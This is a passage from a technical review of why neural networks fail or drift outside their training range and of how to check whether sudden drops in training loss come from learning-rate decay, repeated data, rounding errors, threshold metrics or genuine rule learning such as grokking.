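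| Skin images | patients from other countries |
| Faces labelled with age | blurred faces |
| Amazon reviews | reviews by other users |

Kang and colleagues measured the shift by training a small classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. The main model's predictions were closer to the constant when the classifier could tell them apart more easily. This trend held for three loss functions and for convolutional networks and transformers. The review data are weaker evidence than the rest, because Kang and colleagues kept only the shifted reviews that the model had misclassified, and a model is probably less confident about those anyway. They acknowledge that their measure can also be high when the test inputs are an unusual selection from within the training range.

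In their explanation, training inputs produce internal values that line up with the few directions to which each layer's weights respond strongly. The values from unfamiliar inputs line up less well, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. This leaves the contribution of the biases, the constants that each layer adds. In the networks they examined, that contribution was close to the best constant prediction.

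Predictions do not drift toward the constant when the signal inside the network does not shrink. Kang and colleagues altered handwritten digits with an adversarial method, which chooses small changes that raise the classifier's loss. The internal values grew, and the predictions moved away from the constant. The age model's predictions drifted as expected on blurred faces, but they rose as the researchers added speckled noise. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles.

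Rocha and colleagues reconcile the two accounts by type of network. They expect divergence in regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation, and drift in networks with high-dimensional inputs, normalisation layers or a softmax, the function that turns a classifier's outputs into probabilities. This is a useful rule of thumb, but normalisation cannot be the whole reason for drift, since Kang and colleagues found similar trends in networks without it. A softmax alone isn't enough to cause drift either, because although it keeps probabilities between 0 and 1, if its inputs grow linearly, one class's probability usually approaches 1, far from the class frequencies.

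The way an input leaves the training range probably matters as much. The linear account applies to an input whose values keep growing in a fixed direction. Blurring a photograph or replacing it with a sketch changes the pattern but leaves the pixel values about as large as before. The same unnormalised ReLU classifier could drift towards the class frequencies as an image blurs, but become almost certain of one class if somebody multiplied every pixel by 1,000. A straight line is therefore the better guess for a regression on a few measured quantities that go beyond their recorded values, while drift is the better guess for unfamiliar images or text. Drift is harder to notice because a prediction close to the average does not look like a mistake.

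### Activations that repeat

None of these continuations suits a function that repeats. *Periodic Signal Recovery with Regularized Sine Neural Networks* (Robin, Scaman and Lelarge, 2022) proves that no finite ReLU network can compute a repeating function exactly unless the function is constant. Beyond its last threshold, the network's output is a straight line. A straight line that repeats must be flat, and a repeating function that is flat over a whole period is flat everywhere. A network could still follow the function for many periods before failing, but in the paper's experiments ReLU networks failed within one period of the training range.

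One repair is to build repetition into the hidden units. Ziyin and colleagues proposed an activation called Snake:

Snake(x) = x + sin²(ax)/a

The Snake activation function repeats a pattern around a rising line, and its parameter a sets the frequency. Because Snake never decreases, it avoids many of the local minima that make plain sine units hard to train. A Snake network trained on part of a sine curve continued it with the right frequency but a slightly wrong height. Ziyin and colleagues also prove that a wide enough Snake network can approximate any well-behaved periodic function over the whole number line. Like the universal approximation theorem, this result shows that such a network exists, but not that training will find it.

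*Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks* (2022) repeats the Snake set-up and reports that training often pushed the frequency as high as possible and missed the right values. When the networks had to learn the frequency parameter *a* themselves, they failed to learn even the Snake function.

Robin and colleagues found a related problem with a network that adds up sines and cosines of adjustable frequency. It fitted the data well inside the training range, where many small leftover waves with unrelated frequencies made little difference, but outside the range these waves no longer cancelled. The researchers then spaced the initial frequencies evenly, so that high ones were present from the start, and added a temporary penalty that favoured a few large waves over many small ones. After seeing about three periods of a cosine, the network continued it beyond 100 periods, with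 errors several orders of magnitude smaller than those of ReLU, tanh and Snake networks.

The method needs at least two full periods of data, so it would not apply to the single period in the experiment by Aguilar and colleagues. Small frequency errors also add up, so if a frequency is wrong by 0.1 per cent, the prediction is off by half a cycle after 500 periods. Robin and colleagues found that prediction errors grew with distance for this reason on a more complicated signal with 25 frequencies. They present the method as a demonstration for theorists and make no claim about realistic tasks.

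### Feature maps and the geometry of the input

A feature map puts the assumption into the input instead. The map (sin x, cos x) from the earlier sine experiment places every number on a circle, and the squared distance between the points for x and x′ is

(sin x − sin x′)² + (cos x − cos x′)² = 2 − 2cos(x − x′)

The distance between x and x′ on the circle is zero whenever they differ by a whole number of turns. If the training range runs from −π to π, a test input of 7 is 3.86 beyond the edge of the data on the number line. On the circle, it coincides with 7 − 2π, or about 0.717, which is well inside the range. Because the training range covers the whole circle, every input coincides with a point in that range, however far out it lies on the number line.

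Taking logarithms of the inputs brings distant test inputs closer to the training range but leaves them outside it. The distance between log x and log x′ is |log(x/x′)|, which still grows without limit as x increases. If the training range runs from 1 to 2 and the test goes up to 10, the test region is 8 times as wide as the training range before taking logarithms and 2.3 times as wide after. Logarithms help by turning a power law such as y = x² into a straight line (log y = 2 log x), but the model still has to continue that line beyond the training data.

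Aguilar and colleagues tested both maps on two pretrained models without changing a single weight. TabPFN predicts a missing value in a table from the other rows, and TimesFM forecasts time series. The table gives their errors outside the training range, next to those of a network trained from scratch:

| Model | Sine, from x alone | Sine, with (sin x, cos x) | x², with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
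| TabPFN | 226.2% | 0.1% | 85.4% |
| TimesFM | 8.9% | 1.0% | 28.3% |
| Network trained from scratch | 155.9% | 0.3% | 83.3% |

TabPFN does not predict values outside the range it was given, so mapping the input onto a circle helps it continue the sine, but taking logarithms does not help it continue x². TimesFM already had a low error on the sine without the circle map, probably because repetition is common in the series it was pretrained on. A straight-line fit to the logarithms had an error of 3.2 per cent on x², much lower than that of any of the three models.

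Aguilar and colleagues trained models on planets that orbit other stars at less than half the Earth's distance from the Sun, then predicted the orbital periods of planets further out. A network had an error of 79.0 per cent when trained on the original measurements and 60.9 per cent when trained on their logarithms. A straight-line fit to the logarithms had an error of only 3.8 per cent, because Kepler's third law is a power law and taking logarithms turns a power law into a straight line. The transformation and the model therefore have to suit each other as well as the data.

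### The cost of a wrong assumption

Each of these repairs replaces one assumption with another, and the new one may be false. Suppose somebody uses the map (sin 0.9x, cos 0.9x) for the sine, with a frequency 10 per cent too low. The training range from −π to π now covers nine tenths of the circle. No two training inputs share a point, so the map creates no conflict and a flexible model can fit the data as well as before. But 7 now coincides with 0.02 instead of 0.717. The model will predict about 0.02, and the right answer is 0.66. (A frequency that is too high would make the ends of the training range overlap, and the conflict would show up in the in-range loss.)

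This pattern underlies the earlier result for a map with a frequency 10 per cent too low. The wrong map was still better than none. Outside the range, the error was 0.258 with that map and 0.554 without one. In another test by Aguilar and colleagues, the target combined four repeating variables, and they applied the exact map to only some of them. This was worse than using no map, with errors outside the range between 0.503 and 0.599, compared with 0.353.

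The same risk exists with medical images. When Aguilar and colleagues re-rendered every tissue sample in the same stain colours, the AUC of the tumour network described earlier rose from 0.754 to 0.984 on images from the unseen hospital. When they used a random colour transformation of the same mathematical form, it fell to 0.631.

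## Checking whether the optimiser, the data order or the metric produced the drop

A sudden drop can be an artefact of a falling learning rate, a change in the data, rounding errors, or a score that counts only complete successes.

Most training runs save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights, at regular intervals. To test whether the optimiser, the data order or the metric produced the drop, a researcher can resume training from a checkpoint saved shortly before it, changing only the suspected cause. If the drop disappears or moves, the suspicion was right. If it stays, the network probably did change at that step, but what it learned may still work only inside the training range.

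### A falling learning rate

Many developers of language models use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and then falls towards zero. The loss falls slowly during the constant phase and drops sharply as soon as the rate begins to fall. In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 210 million weights for 33,000 steps and started the decay after 26,400. Validation perplexity, which is the exponential of the validation loss, fell sharply during the decay. When they changed the shape of the decay, the shape of the drop also changed. The older cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually over the whole run and produces no such drop. According to *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), improvement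 under a cosine schedule slows at the end.

A model with a single weight w is enough to reproduce the effect. Let the loss be hw²/2, where h is the curvature, so the best value of w is 0. A batch's estimate of the slope is hw plus random noise with variance s². With learning rate η, the update is

new w = (1 − ηh)·w − η·noise

Every step shrinks the existing variance of w by the factor (1 − ηh)² and adds η²s² of new variance. After many steps at one rate, the variance V settles where the two effects balance:

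V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²s², which gives V = ηs² / (h(2 − ηh))

The average loss above the minimum is hV/2, or

excess loss = ηs² / (2(2 − ηh))

For h = s = 1, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the excess loss from 0.026 to 0.0025. The average value of w is 0 before and after the cut, so the loss falls only because w fluctuates less. The gap between the excess loss and its new level is multiplied by 0.99² at each step, so 95 per cent of the drop happens in about 150 steps and would look vertical on a chart of 100,000 steps.

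When ηh is small, the excess loss is close to ηs²/4 and no longer depends on the curvature. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) derive this result in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* and check it on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million weights. They trained it for 9,000 steps and then lowered the learning rate over another 1,000 steps, to a different final value in each run. For the larger final values, the validation loss was 3.145 + 110 × the final rate, so lowering the final rate by 0.0004 reduced the loss by 0.044. The loss rose again when the final rate was below about 0.00005, which they attribute to the rate falling too fast for the weights to settle.

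#### The river valley

The one-weight model makes no progress, but a real network also has directions in which its loss keeps falling. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, conjecture that the loss surface resembles a steep-sided valley with a river running gently downhill along its floor. A high learning rate moves the weights quickly along the river but also makes them bounce between the hillsides, which adds a loss proportional to the rate. When the rate falls, the weights bounce less and sink towards the floor.

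This account is the main reason not to dismiss a drop that comes with learning-rate decay, because the drop may reveal real progress made earlier in the run. Suppose the steep direction has h = s = 1 as before, and the floor starts at a loss of 0.02 and falls by η × 10⁻⁶ each step. One run uses a learning rate of η = 0.1 for 100,000 steps and then cuts it to 0.01, and another uses 0.01 from the start.

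| Run | Height of the floor | Loss from bouncing | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate 0.1, just before the cut | 0.0100 | 0.0263 | 0.0363 |
| Rate 0.1, soon after the cut to 0.01 | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |
| Rate 0.01 throughout, at the same step | 0.0190 | 0.0025 | 0.0215 |

The first run has the higher loss just before the cut and the lower one soon after it. The drop of 0.024 comes entirely from reduced bouncing, while the run's final advantage of 0.009 over the other run comes from the 100,000 steps in which its curve looked worse. A drop during decay therefore doesn't reliably show when a network learned something, and it can't show that the network learned nothing. *Through the River* (2025) points out that the flat stretch before the decay also makes it hard to judge how good the model already is.

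Wen and colleagues tested the valley picture on GPT-2 by measuring the loss along straight lines between pairs of checkpoints. Between two checkpoints from the constant phase, the loss dipped and rose again, as it would across a valley. Between the start and end of a decay, it fell smoothly. In *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026) found both shapes in a language model with 160 million weights and an image classifier with 334,000. In both networks, the weights moved much less during the decay than before it, even though most of the visible improvement came during the decay.

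Wen and colleagues suggest that the valley's steep directions come from words that nobody could predict with certainty. In their toy language, the network has to predict a resident's name from a city, and each city has its own distribution of names. They prove that a city's contribution to the steepness equals the chance that two residents picked at random have different names. That chance is 0 if everyone has the same name and 0.5 if residents are split evenly between two names. In this setting, the network learns the near-certain names at the high learning rate, and the decay mainly corrects the probabilities of the uncertain ones. If real text behaves in the same way, the network would mostly have learned a rule with one right answer before the drop.

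Besides the valley, another possible explanation comes from the theory of convex problems, whose loss surface is a single bowl. Belloni and colleagues describe work by Schaipp and colleagues, who found that the loss curve of a large model closely resembles a theoretical bound for such problems. *ScheduleFree+* (2026) also reports that bounds of this kind can predict the precise shape of the curve from the schedule. Belloni and colleagues found that a weak form of convexity held at nearly every point along the training path for both of their networks. The two explanations are compatible, since a valley can be convex, and under either one the loss can drop without the network discovering anything.

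More recent results agree that the schedule controls much of the drop. *Asymptotic Risk of Learning-Rate Schedules for Least-Squares Regression with Discretely Distributed Features* (2026) proves that, in its setting, the part of the error due to noise never vanishes with a constant learning rate, but does vanish if the rate decays over a fixed fraction of the run, however small. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) predicts the loss of models trained on images and text as the loss at a constant rate minus a term for the decay. That term depends on the schedule through a single number, which adds up the recent cuts in the rate over the run. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to optimisers with momentum, which keep part of the previous step's motion. It finds that momentum speeds up progress along a flat and nearly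 straight river mainly by allowing a larger learning rate.

#### Holding the rate constant

A drop in loss caused by learning-rate decay starts at the same step as the decay, whatever the seed, and moves if the decay is rescheduled. A control run tests this by resuming from the last checkpoint before the decay and keeping the learning rate constant. If the loss then stays on its plateau, the decay produced the drop.

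Averaging the weights of several checkpoints from this control run can show whether noise was hiding its progress. In the one-weight model, the average of four widely spaced checkpoints has a quarter of the variance, so the excess loss falls from 0.026 to 0.0066 without lowering the learning rate. *WSM* (2025) shows that the average of four consecutive checkpoints equals the first checkpoint plus three quarters of the next update, half of the one after it and a quarter of the last, which amounts to a linear decay applied afterwards. If the averaged weights do about as well as the decayed ones, the constant-rate run had made the same progress, but noise was hiding it.

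*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison while training language models on long texts. Single checkpoints at a constant learning rate did clearly worse than models with a decayed rate and the same amount of training. The average of the last four checkpoints closely matched the decayed models across 25 combinations of training budgets. At a much larger scale, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that averaging checkpoints from the constant phase raised mean accuracy on 12 benchmarks by 2 to 4 points, and that this advantage narrowed once the rate began to fall.

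Averaging weights does not always recover the whole drop. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) found that replacing learning-rate decay entirely with averaging gave consistently worse results, even after heavy tuning. During decay, each new update starts from weights that fluctuate less, whereas the updates behind an average were all computed while the weights were still fluctuating widely. A gap between the averaged and decayed models is therefore weak evidence that something new happened during the decay.

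The lower loss also does not guarantee a model that adapts better to further training. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. The best models trained with a decaying learning rate had validation losses 0.071 and 0.127 lower, respectively, than those trained with a constant rate. After further training on examples of instructions and good responses, however, the constant-rate models scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher on tests. The 0.3-point difference is small enough to be chance. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar result: models trained with shorter decays forgot less when learning new material, even when their original loss was worse. Neither paper tested models outside a stated training range.

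### Repeated data and changes of mixture

An epoch is one complete pass through the training data. In the first epoch, the network trains on every example for the first time, so the training loss on each new batch is close to the loss on unseen data. From the second epoch onwards, the training loss is the loss on examples the network has already seen. If the network has memorised them, the training loss drops suddenly at the boundary between epochs.

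In *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, a post on the fast.ai research group's website, Howard and Whitaker (2023) describe a training loss that fell in steps. They trained a pretrained language model for three epochs on multiple-choice science questions. The loss fell from 0.8 to 0.5 at the end of the first epoch and from 0.5 to under 0.2 at the end of the second, but hardly improved during the second and third epochs. They first suspected a bug in their training software, because a program that accidentally trains on the validation set produces similar jumps. Other developers then reported the same pattern with different software.

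Memorisation explains the steps. Suppose the loss on an unseen question is always 0.8, and training on a question once lowers the loss on that question alone by 0.3. The curve then stays at 0.8 for the whole first epoch and drops to 0.5 with the first batch of the second. The network improved one question at a time throughout the first epoch, not suddenly at the boundary, but the improvement appears in the curve only when the questions repeat.

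Howard and Whitaker tested the memorisation hypothesis in a two-epoch run that kept the questions in the same order and raised and then lowered the learning rate within each epoch. If the network was memorising, it should have remembered the questions it saw at a high rate better than those it saw at a low rate. The second epoch fitted this prediction. The training loss stayed high for the first few batches, which the network had first seen while the rate was still low, and then fell sharply. It rose near the end of the epoch, on questions from late in the first epoch, when the rate was low again. The validation loss got worse while the training loss fell. These runs came from one competition task, and the post offers memorisation as a hypothesis, but it's hard to think of another explanation for a training loss that rises where memorisation predicts it will.

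Dremov and colleagues later measured this kind of memory directly by calculating a trained model's perplexity on the training batches in their original order. The model from just before the learning rate decay did best on the most recent batches it had seen, and this advantage ended abruptly at the first batches it had not seen. After the decay, the curve of perplexity against batch order was U-shaped, because the learning rate was almost zero when the last batches arrived and they changed the model little. So even in ordinary pretraining, the loss on a batch depends on when the model saw it and at what learning rate.

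Steps in training loss that come from repeated data occur exactly one epoch apart, without improving validation loss. Reshuffling the data at each epoch doesn't remove them, because every example in the second epoch is still a repeat. The right control is to resume training from the end of an epoch with fresh examples from the same source. If fresh examples are scarce, a researcher can instead compare the checkpoints on either side of the step by calculating their loss on the same set of unseen examples, which requires no further training.

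A change in the mixture of training data can produce a sudden drop in loss even if the network has memorised nothing. Suppose a language model has a loss of 3.0 on web pages and 1.0 on computer code. If a fifth of the training text is code, the average loss is 2.6. If the developers raise the share of code to a half, the average drops to 2.0 at the next batch, before training on the new mixture has changed any weights. Sorting the data by difficulty or by source can have the same effect.

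If the training loss drops only because the data mixture changed, plotting the loss separately for each source will reveal this, because neither line will move at the switch. The loss on a fixed validation set won't drop either, provided that its mixture didn't change at the same time. If the loss falls more slowly after the switch, the network may be learning from the new data. A control run that continues with the old mixture shows how much of that later fall would have happened anyway.

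### Rounding errors

The third cause mostly affects long runs on small tasks, in which the network has already fitted every training example. The training loss stays near zero, jumps, and then falls steeply back. A chart that begins near the top of the jump shows only the fall.

A classifier's softmax calculates the probabilities from one score per class, known as a logit. If the correct logit exceeds the only other one by a gap g, the standard loss is

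loss = log(1 + e^(−g))

Computers usually calculate this in 32-bit arithmetic, in which the next number above 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³. Once g reaches 24 ln 2, or about 16.6, e^(−g) is at most half that spacing, so rounding to the nearest number makes 1 + e^(−g) exactly 1. The computed probability of the correct class is then exactly 1 and the loss exactly 0. The gradient for the correct logit is this probability minus 1, so it is also exactly 0. The gradient for the wrong logit is that logit's own probability, which is tiny but which the computer can still store. The two gradients should sum to zero, but now only the gradient for the wrong logit is nonzero.

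Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, call this softmax collapse. They trained networks on modular addition, in which sums wrap round after a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Accuracy on held-out sums stopped improving when collapse began, which happened later with 64-bit arithmetic than with 32-bit. Collapse can therefore prevent grokking, a jump in held-out accuracy long after a network has fitted the training data.

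#### From a missing gradient to a spike

In *Grokking or Glitching?*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) show how the missing gradient leads to loss spikes, which Thilak and colleagues earlier named the slingshot mechanism. The leftover gradients push the last layer's weights in one common direction, and the network's internal values drift in the opposite direction. Each drift strengthens the other, so both grow exponentially. Eventually the gap for some examples shrinks below the threshold, and the gradient for their correct class returns.

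The optimiser then overreacts. Adam, the standard choice for large networks, sets each weight's step to roughly

learning rate × (recent average gradient) / (recent typical size of the gradient + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. After a long period of collapse, the typical size in the denominator is close to zero, so a gradient that returns suddenly produces a large step. Liu and colleagues observed steps of about 0.00001 before a spike and about 0.0004 at the spike. The larger steps sent the loss back to the level of random guessing.

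They also estimate the step size. If the gradient rises from 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, Adam's step at a learning rate of 0.001 is about 0.0004, as observed. But by the same formula, a steady gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁹ would already give steps of 0.00023. The estimate therefore explains the size of the large step better than it explains why the steps before it were small.

The experiments with 64-bit arithmetic are more convincing than the estimate. The spikes disappeared when Liu and colleagues trained in 64-bit arithmetic, and also when they used it only to calculate the loss and kept the weights in 32 bits. Forcing the gradients to cancel, as they should, also removed the spikes. With 32-bit arithmetic and no correction, spikes appeared in all 20 runs of four network designs on CIFAR-10 photographs, with five seeds per design. A fifth design, ResNet18, did not produce spikes, apparently because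 it learned fast enough to avoid the exponential growth.

#### Spikes and held-out accuracy

On modular division with numbers below 97, each spike came with a step up in test accuracy, which reached 100 per cent after 500,000 training steps. Liu and colleagues suggest that the spikes move the network away from its current solution and let it find one that generalises better. This is the strongest case for treating such an event as learning. But the test problems in such tasks are held-out pairs from the same table of numbers, so even perfect accuracy only shows success inside the training range.

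Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen reported in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (October 2026) that spikes can also do harm. They rewrote the loss so that the computer never adds a tiny number to 1, which removed the spikes in 32-bit arithmetic. They then compared the two versions on modular problems. In the first problem they used weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

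| Problem | Standard loss, with spikes | Corrected loss, without spikes |
|---|---|---|
| a + b, modulo 31, with weight decay | slower, ending at 94% test accuracy | faster, ending at 100% |
| a² + b², modulo 97, without weight decay or layer normalisation | 61% before the spike, 23% after it | continues smoothly to 85% |

The first row is an average over five seeds. The corrected loss was faster with every seed, but the difference in final accuracy is less certain because the 94 per cent figure has a spread of about 5 points.

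Barron and colleagues offer an explanation for why spikes sometimes seem to help. If a network applies layer normalisation just before its output and uses no weight decay, a spike enlarges the weights before the normalisation. This leaves the output unchanged but makes every later step smaller relative to the weights, so the spike acts as an accidental cut in the learning rate. This may explain the steps in accuracy on modular division, since Liu and colleagues used no weight decay and largely followed the set-up in which Thilak and colleagues had first seen the spikes.

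A tenfold change in the constant ε, which few people adjust, can determine whether the curve has spikes. Barron and colleagues show that, with weight decay, the gap stops growing near log(1/ε). This limit is 18.4 for the common setting of 10⁻⁸, just above the 32-bit threshold of 16.6, and 16.1 for 10⁻⁷, just below it.

#### Where to suspect rounding

The signs to look for are a training loss of exactly zero, training accuracy of 100 per cent, and recurring spikes. The control run resumes from a checkpoint saved before the first spike and calculates the loss in 64-bit arithmetic or with the corrected formula.

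Rounding is a less likely cause in a large language model. When Liu and colleagues trained an image network on small batches, about half the examples collapsed after a million steps, but the others kept the gradients from vanishing and no spike appeared. In a language model with 110 million weights, about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in each step had a loss of exactly zero. Barron and colleagues also say that the extreme gaps in their experiments are uncommon in standard large-scale training. In Liu and colleagues' language model, the 64-bit control also changed more than the rounding. After 100,000 steps, the average logit was 183 with a 32-bit loss and 498 with a 64-bit one.

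### Scores with a threshold

People often track training with a score such as accuracy instead of the loss. They can then mistake a sudden drop in the error rate for a sudden drop in loss, although the two can behave very differently. They differ most when the score has a threshold and gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right.

Exact-match accuracy counts an answer as correct only if every token in it is correct. If a network gets each token right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets a ten-token answer entirely right with probability p¹⁰. Suppose p rises by 5 percentage points every 1,000 steps:

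| Training step | Per-token accuracy | Exact match on ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2,000 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 4,000 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 6,000 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 8,000 | 90% | 34.9% |
| 9,000 | 95% | 59.9% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

Per-token accuracy rises in a straight line, but exact match gains less than 3 points in the first 4,000 steps and 65 points in the last 2,000. On a test of 100 questions, the expected number of fully correct answers at step 2,000 is 0.6, so the score may well be zero. A chart of exact match would show a long plateau followed by what looks like a sudden ability, although the network improved at the same pace throughout.

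The size of the effect depends on how much mistakes cluster. If the network always gets either all ten tokens right or all ten wrong, exact match equals per-token accuracy and the jump disappears. Real answers probably fall between this case and fully independent mistakes, because one wrong digit in a calculation often makes the next one wrong too.

Ordinary accuracy also has a threshold, because it only records which answer the network ranks first. Suppose every question in a test has two options, and the probability the network gives to the right one rises from 45 to 55 per cent on each question. Accuracy goes from 0 to 100 per cent, while the loss, which is minus the logarithm of that probability, only falls from 0.80 to 0.60.

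A score can improve while the loss gets worse. In another three-epoch run by Howard and Whitaker, the validation loss got worse in the last epoch while the competition's score, which depends on where the right answer ranks among the model's top three, kept improving. The model had become overconfident. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 1 per cent instead of 20, the loss on that question rises from 1.6 to 4.6, but the right answer may keep its place in the ranking. Conversely, Qiao and colleagues cite work on long texts which suggests that task scores can level off while measures based on probabilities still show changes in the model.

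Saved checkpoints can be scored again, without a new training run, using a measure that gives partial credit, such as per-token accuracy or the average log-probability of the right answer. If that measure improves steadily through the jump, a threshold in the original metric produced the jump, and there is no longer a reason to think that something special happened to the network at that step. The ability can still be real and useful, since a network that gets 95 per cent of full answers right is better than one that gets none.

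### When two causes coincide

Developers often change several things at once. Many now add a mid-training stage between the main pretraining and the final tuning. In this stage they switch to a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture of text and lower the learning rate further. If the loss drops at the start of the stage, we can't tell from the timing alone whether the new data, the lower learning rate or both caused it.

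*Covenant-72B* (2026) reports that a language model with 72 billion weights improved from 62.5 to 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, during its final annealing phase, which lasted 90 of the run's 6,190 steps. Its scores on the other six benchmarks each changed by less than a point, and four of them fell, so this does not look like a general improvement. The model also trained on about 14 billion tokens of text during the phase, so comparing the scores before and after doesn't show whether the lower learning rate or the text caused the gain on MMLU.

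Yano and colleagues tested the effect of the learning rate separately from that of the data. They took models pretrained at a constant rate and trained them on the same mid-training mixture in two versions, one with the rate held constant and one with the rate falling to zero. With the falling rate, validation loss was 0.062 lower for the smaller model and 0.102 lower for the larger. Both versions used the same mixture, so the learning rate caused these differences. Measuring the effect of the mixture would require a third version that keeps the original pretraining text and uses the same falling rate.

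## Sudden learning of a rule: plateaus and grokking

Some abrupt drops pass all of these checks. In several experiments, researchers examined a network before and after such a drop and found that it had started to solve the task in a new way. These experiments are the best evidence for interpreting a drop as understanding, but few of the researchers tested the network outside its training range.

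### From copying to completing a matrix

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and in a matrix of rank 2 every row is a mixture of the same two patterns, so the visible entries often determine the missing ones. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a small BERT model, a transformer that fills in hidden parts of its input, on 7 × 7 matrices of rank 2 with about 30 per cent of the entries missing. After a long plateau, the loss fell sharply at about step 15,000. Neither the learning-rate schedule nor repeated data can explain the drop, because the learning rate stayed constant and every step used 256 new matrices.

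During the plateau, the model copied the visible entries and answered 0 for the missing ones. Its mean squared error on the missing entries was 0.224, close to the 0.222 expected from always answering 0, which is the variance of the entries. When the researchers filled the gaps with the symbol for 0.44, the model returned values close to 0.44, as it would if it were copying.

After the drop, the error on missing entries was about 0.013. Many attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how much each position draws on the others, now concentrated on the row or column of the entry in question. Forcing all the heads to spread their attention evenly had made no difference during the plateau, but now it raised the error to 0.218, almost the plateau level. The model was more accurate than nuclear norm minimisation, a standard method for this task, so it had not simply rediscovered that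 method.

Gopalani and colleagues then tested the model on matrices unlike those in training. The error stayed low when they drew the entries from other distributions, but almost all of those entries still lay between −2 and 2, as in training. The model did about as well as nuclear norm minimisation when they changed the number of rows or the rank, but clearly worse when they changed the number of columns, probably because it had learned to represent positions by column in a seven-column grid. The model had learned a new procedure, but how far it extended depended on which property of the matrices changed.

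A similar curve can also appear when a model learns much less. When the researchers trained a GPT model, which produces its output one token at a time, the loss again dropped suddenly, but the model had only learned to copy the visible entries.

### Progress during the plateau

The change inside a network can begin well before the loss falls. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to read 16 numbers and output the first one, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. For an input that starts 5, 9, 16, the output should start 5, 14, 8. Every training step again used new examples.

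During the plateau, the model got the first output right, which only requires copying, then mostly repeated itself. Early in training, about 80 per cent of its outputs matched the next output, compared with about 6 per cent in the correct answers. The vectors it computed at different positions had become nearly parallel, so the later layers had little to distinguish one position from another.

The share of attention on the relevant inputs rose noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss hardly moved. To test whether attention was the bottleneck, Gopalani and Hu scaled the attention on the relevant inputs from the start of training. Multiplying it by ten shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. Starting with the attention and input layers of a fully trained network removed the plateau, but starting with only its other layers did not. In this task, then,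 the plateau was the time the network took to learn which inputs to combine.

The researchers also found repetition and near-parallel internal values early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, two families of openly available language models. The symptoms therefore aren't limited to toy tasks, but this doesn't show that a large model is learning a rule during a plateau.

### Grammar in a masked language model

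In a more realistic case, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT language models on books and Wikipedia to predict hidden words in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps with all three seeds.

As the loss dropped, some attention heads began to focus on words directly linked by grammar, such as an adjective and the noun it describes. The models then improved at BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers a grammatically acceptable sentence to a nearly identical unacceptable one. Both changes also appeared in measures without a threshold, so they were not artifacts of the metric.

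To test whether the first change caused the second, Chen and colleagues penalised attention between grammatically linked words during training. After 100,000 steps, these models scored 67 per cent on BLiMP, compared with 74 per cent for ordinary ones, and their loss was 2.02 instead of 1.77. They never showed the sudden improvement in grammar. This is much stronger evidence of causation than two curves that rise together. But guessing would score 50 per cent, so the models must have learned some grammar by other means. Rewarding this attention throughout training also raised the loss, to 2.39. Models penalised for only the first 3,000 steps did slightly better than ordinary ones at 100,000 steps, but this advantage faded with longer training.

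Chen and colleagues also warn that a smooth loss curve can hide sudden changes in particular abilities. Suppose one word in 1,000 depends on a certain skill, and the loss on those words suddenly falls from 5 to 0. The average loss falls by only 0.005, too little to notice on a chart. The absence of a visible drop is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned nothing new. BLiMP is not a clear test of extrapolation, because it tests ordinary English grammar, which is common in books and Wikipedia.

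### Grokking on a table of sums

The most famous sudden improvements come from arithmetic tables. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on some cells of the complete table of an operation on the numbers below 97, then tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes between 4 and 6.

In their best-known run, on division modulo 97 with half of the table in training, training accuracy was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out cells stayed near chance until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. The delay was longer with less data. On another operation, with 25 to 30 per cent of the table in training, removing 1 per cent of the data lengthened the delay by 40 to 50 per cent. With much more data, accuracy on training and held-out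 cells tended to rise together. The jump did not always happen. On x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network only memorised its examples, even with 95 per cent of the table in training.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Accuracy on the remaining pairs jumped after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

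The network had learned to add by rotation. It turns each number a into an angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It then adds the two angles with the standard identities, such as

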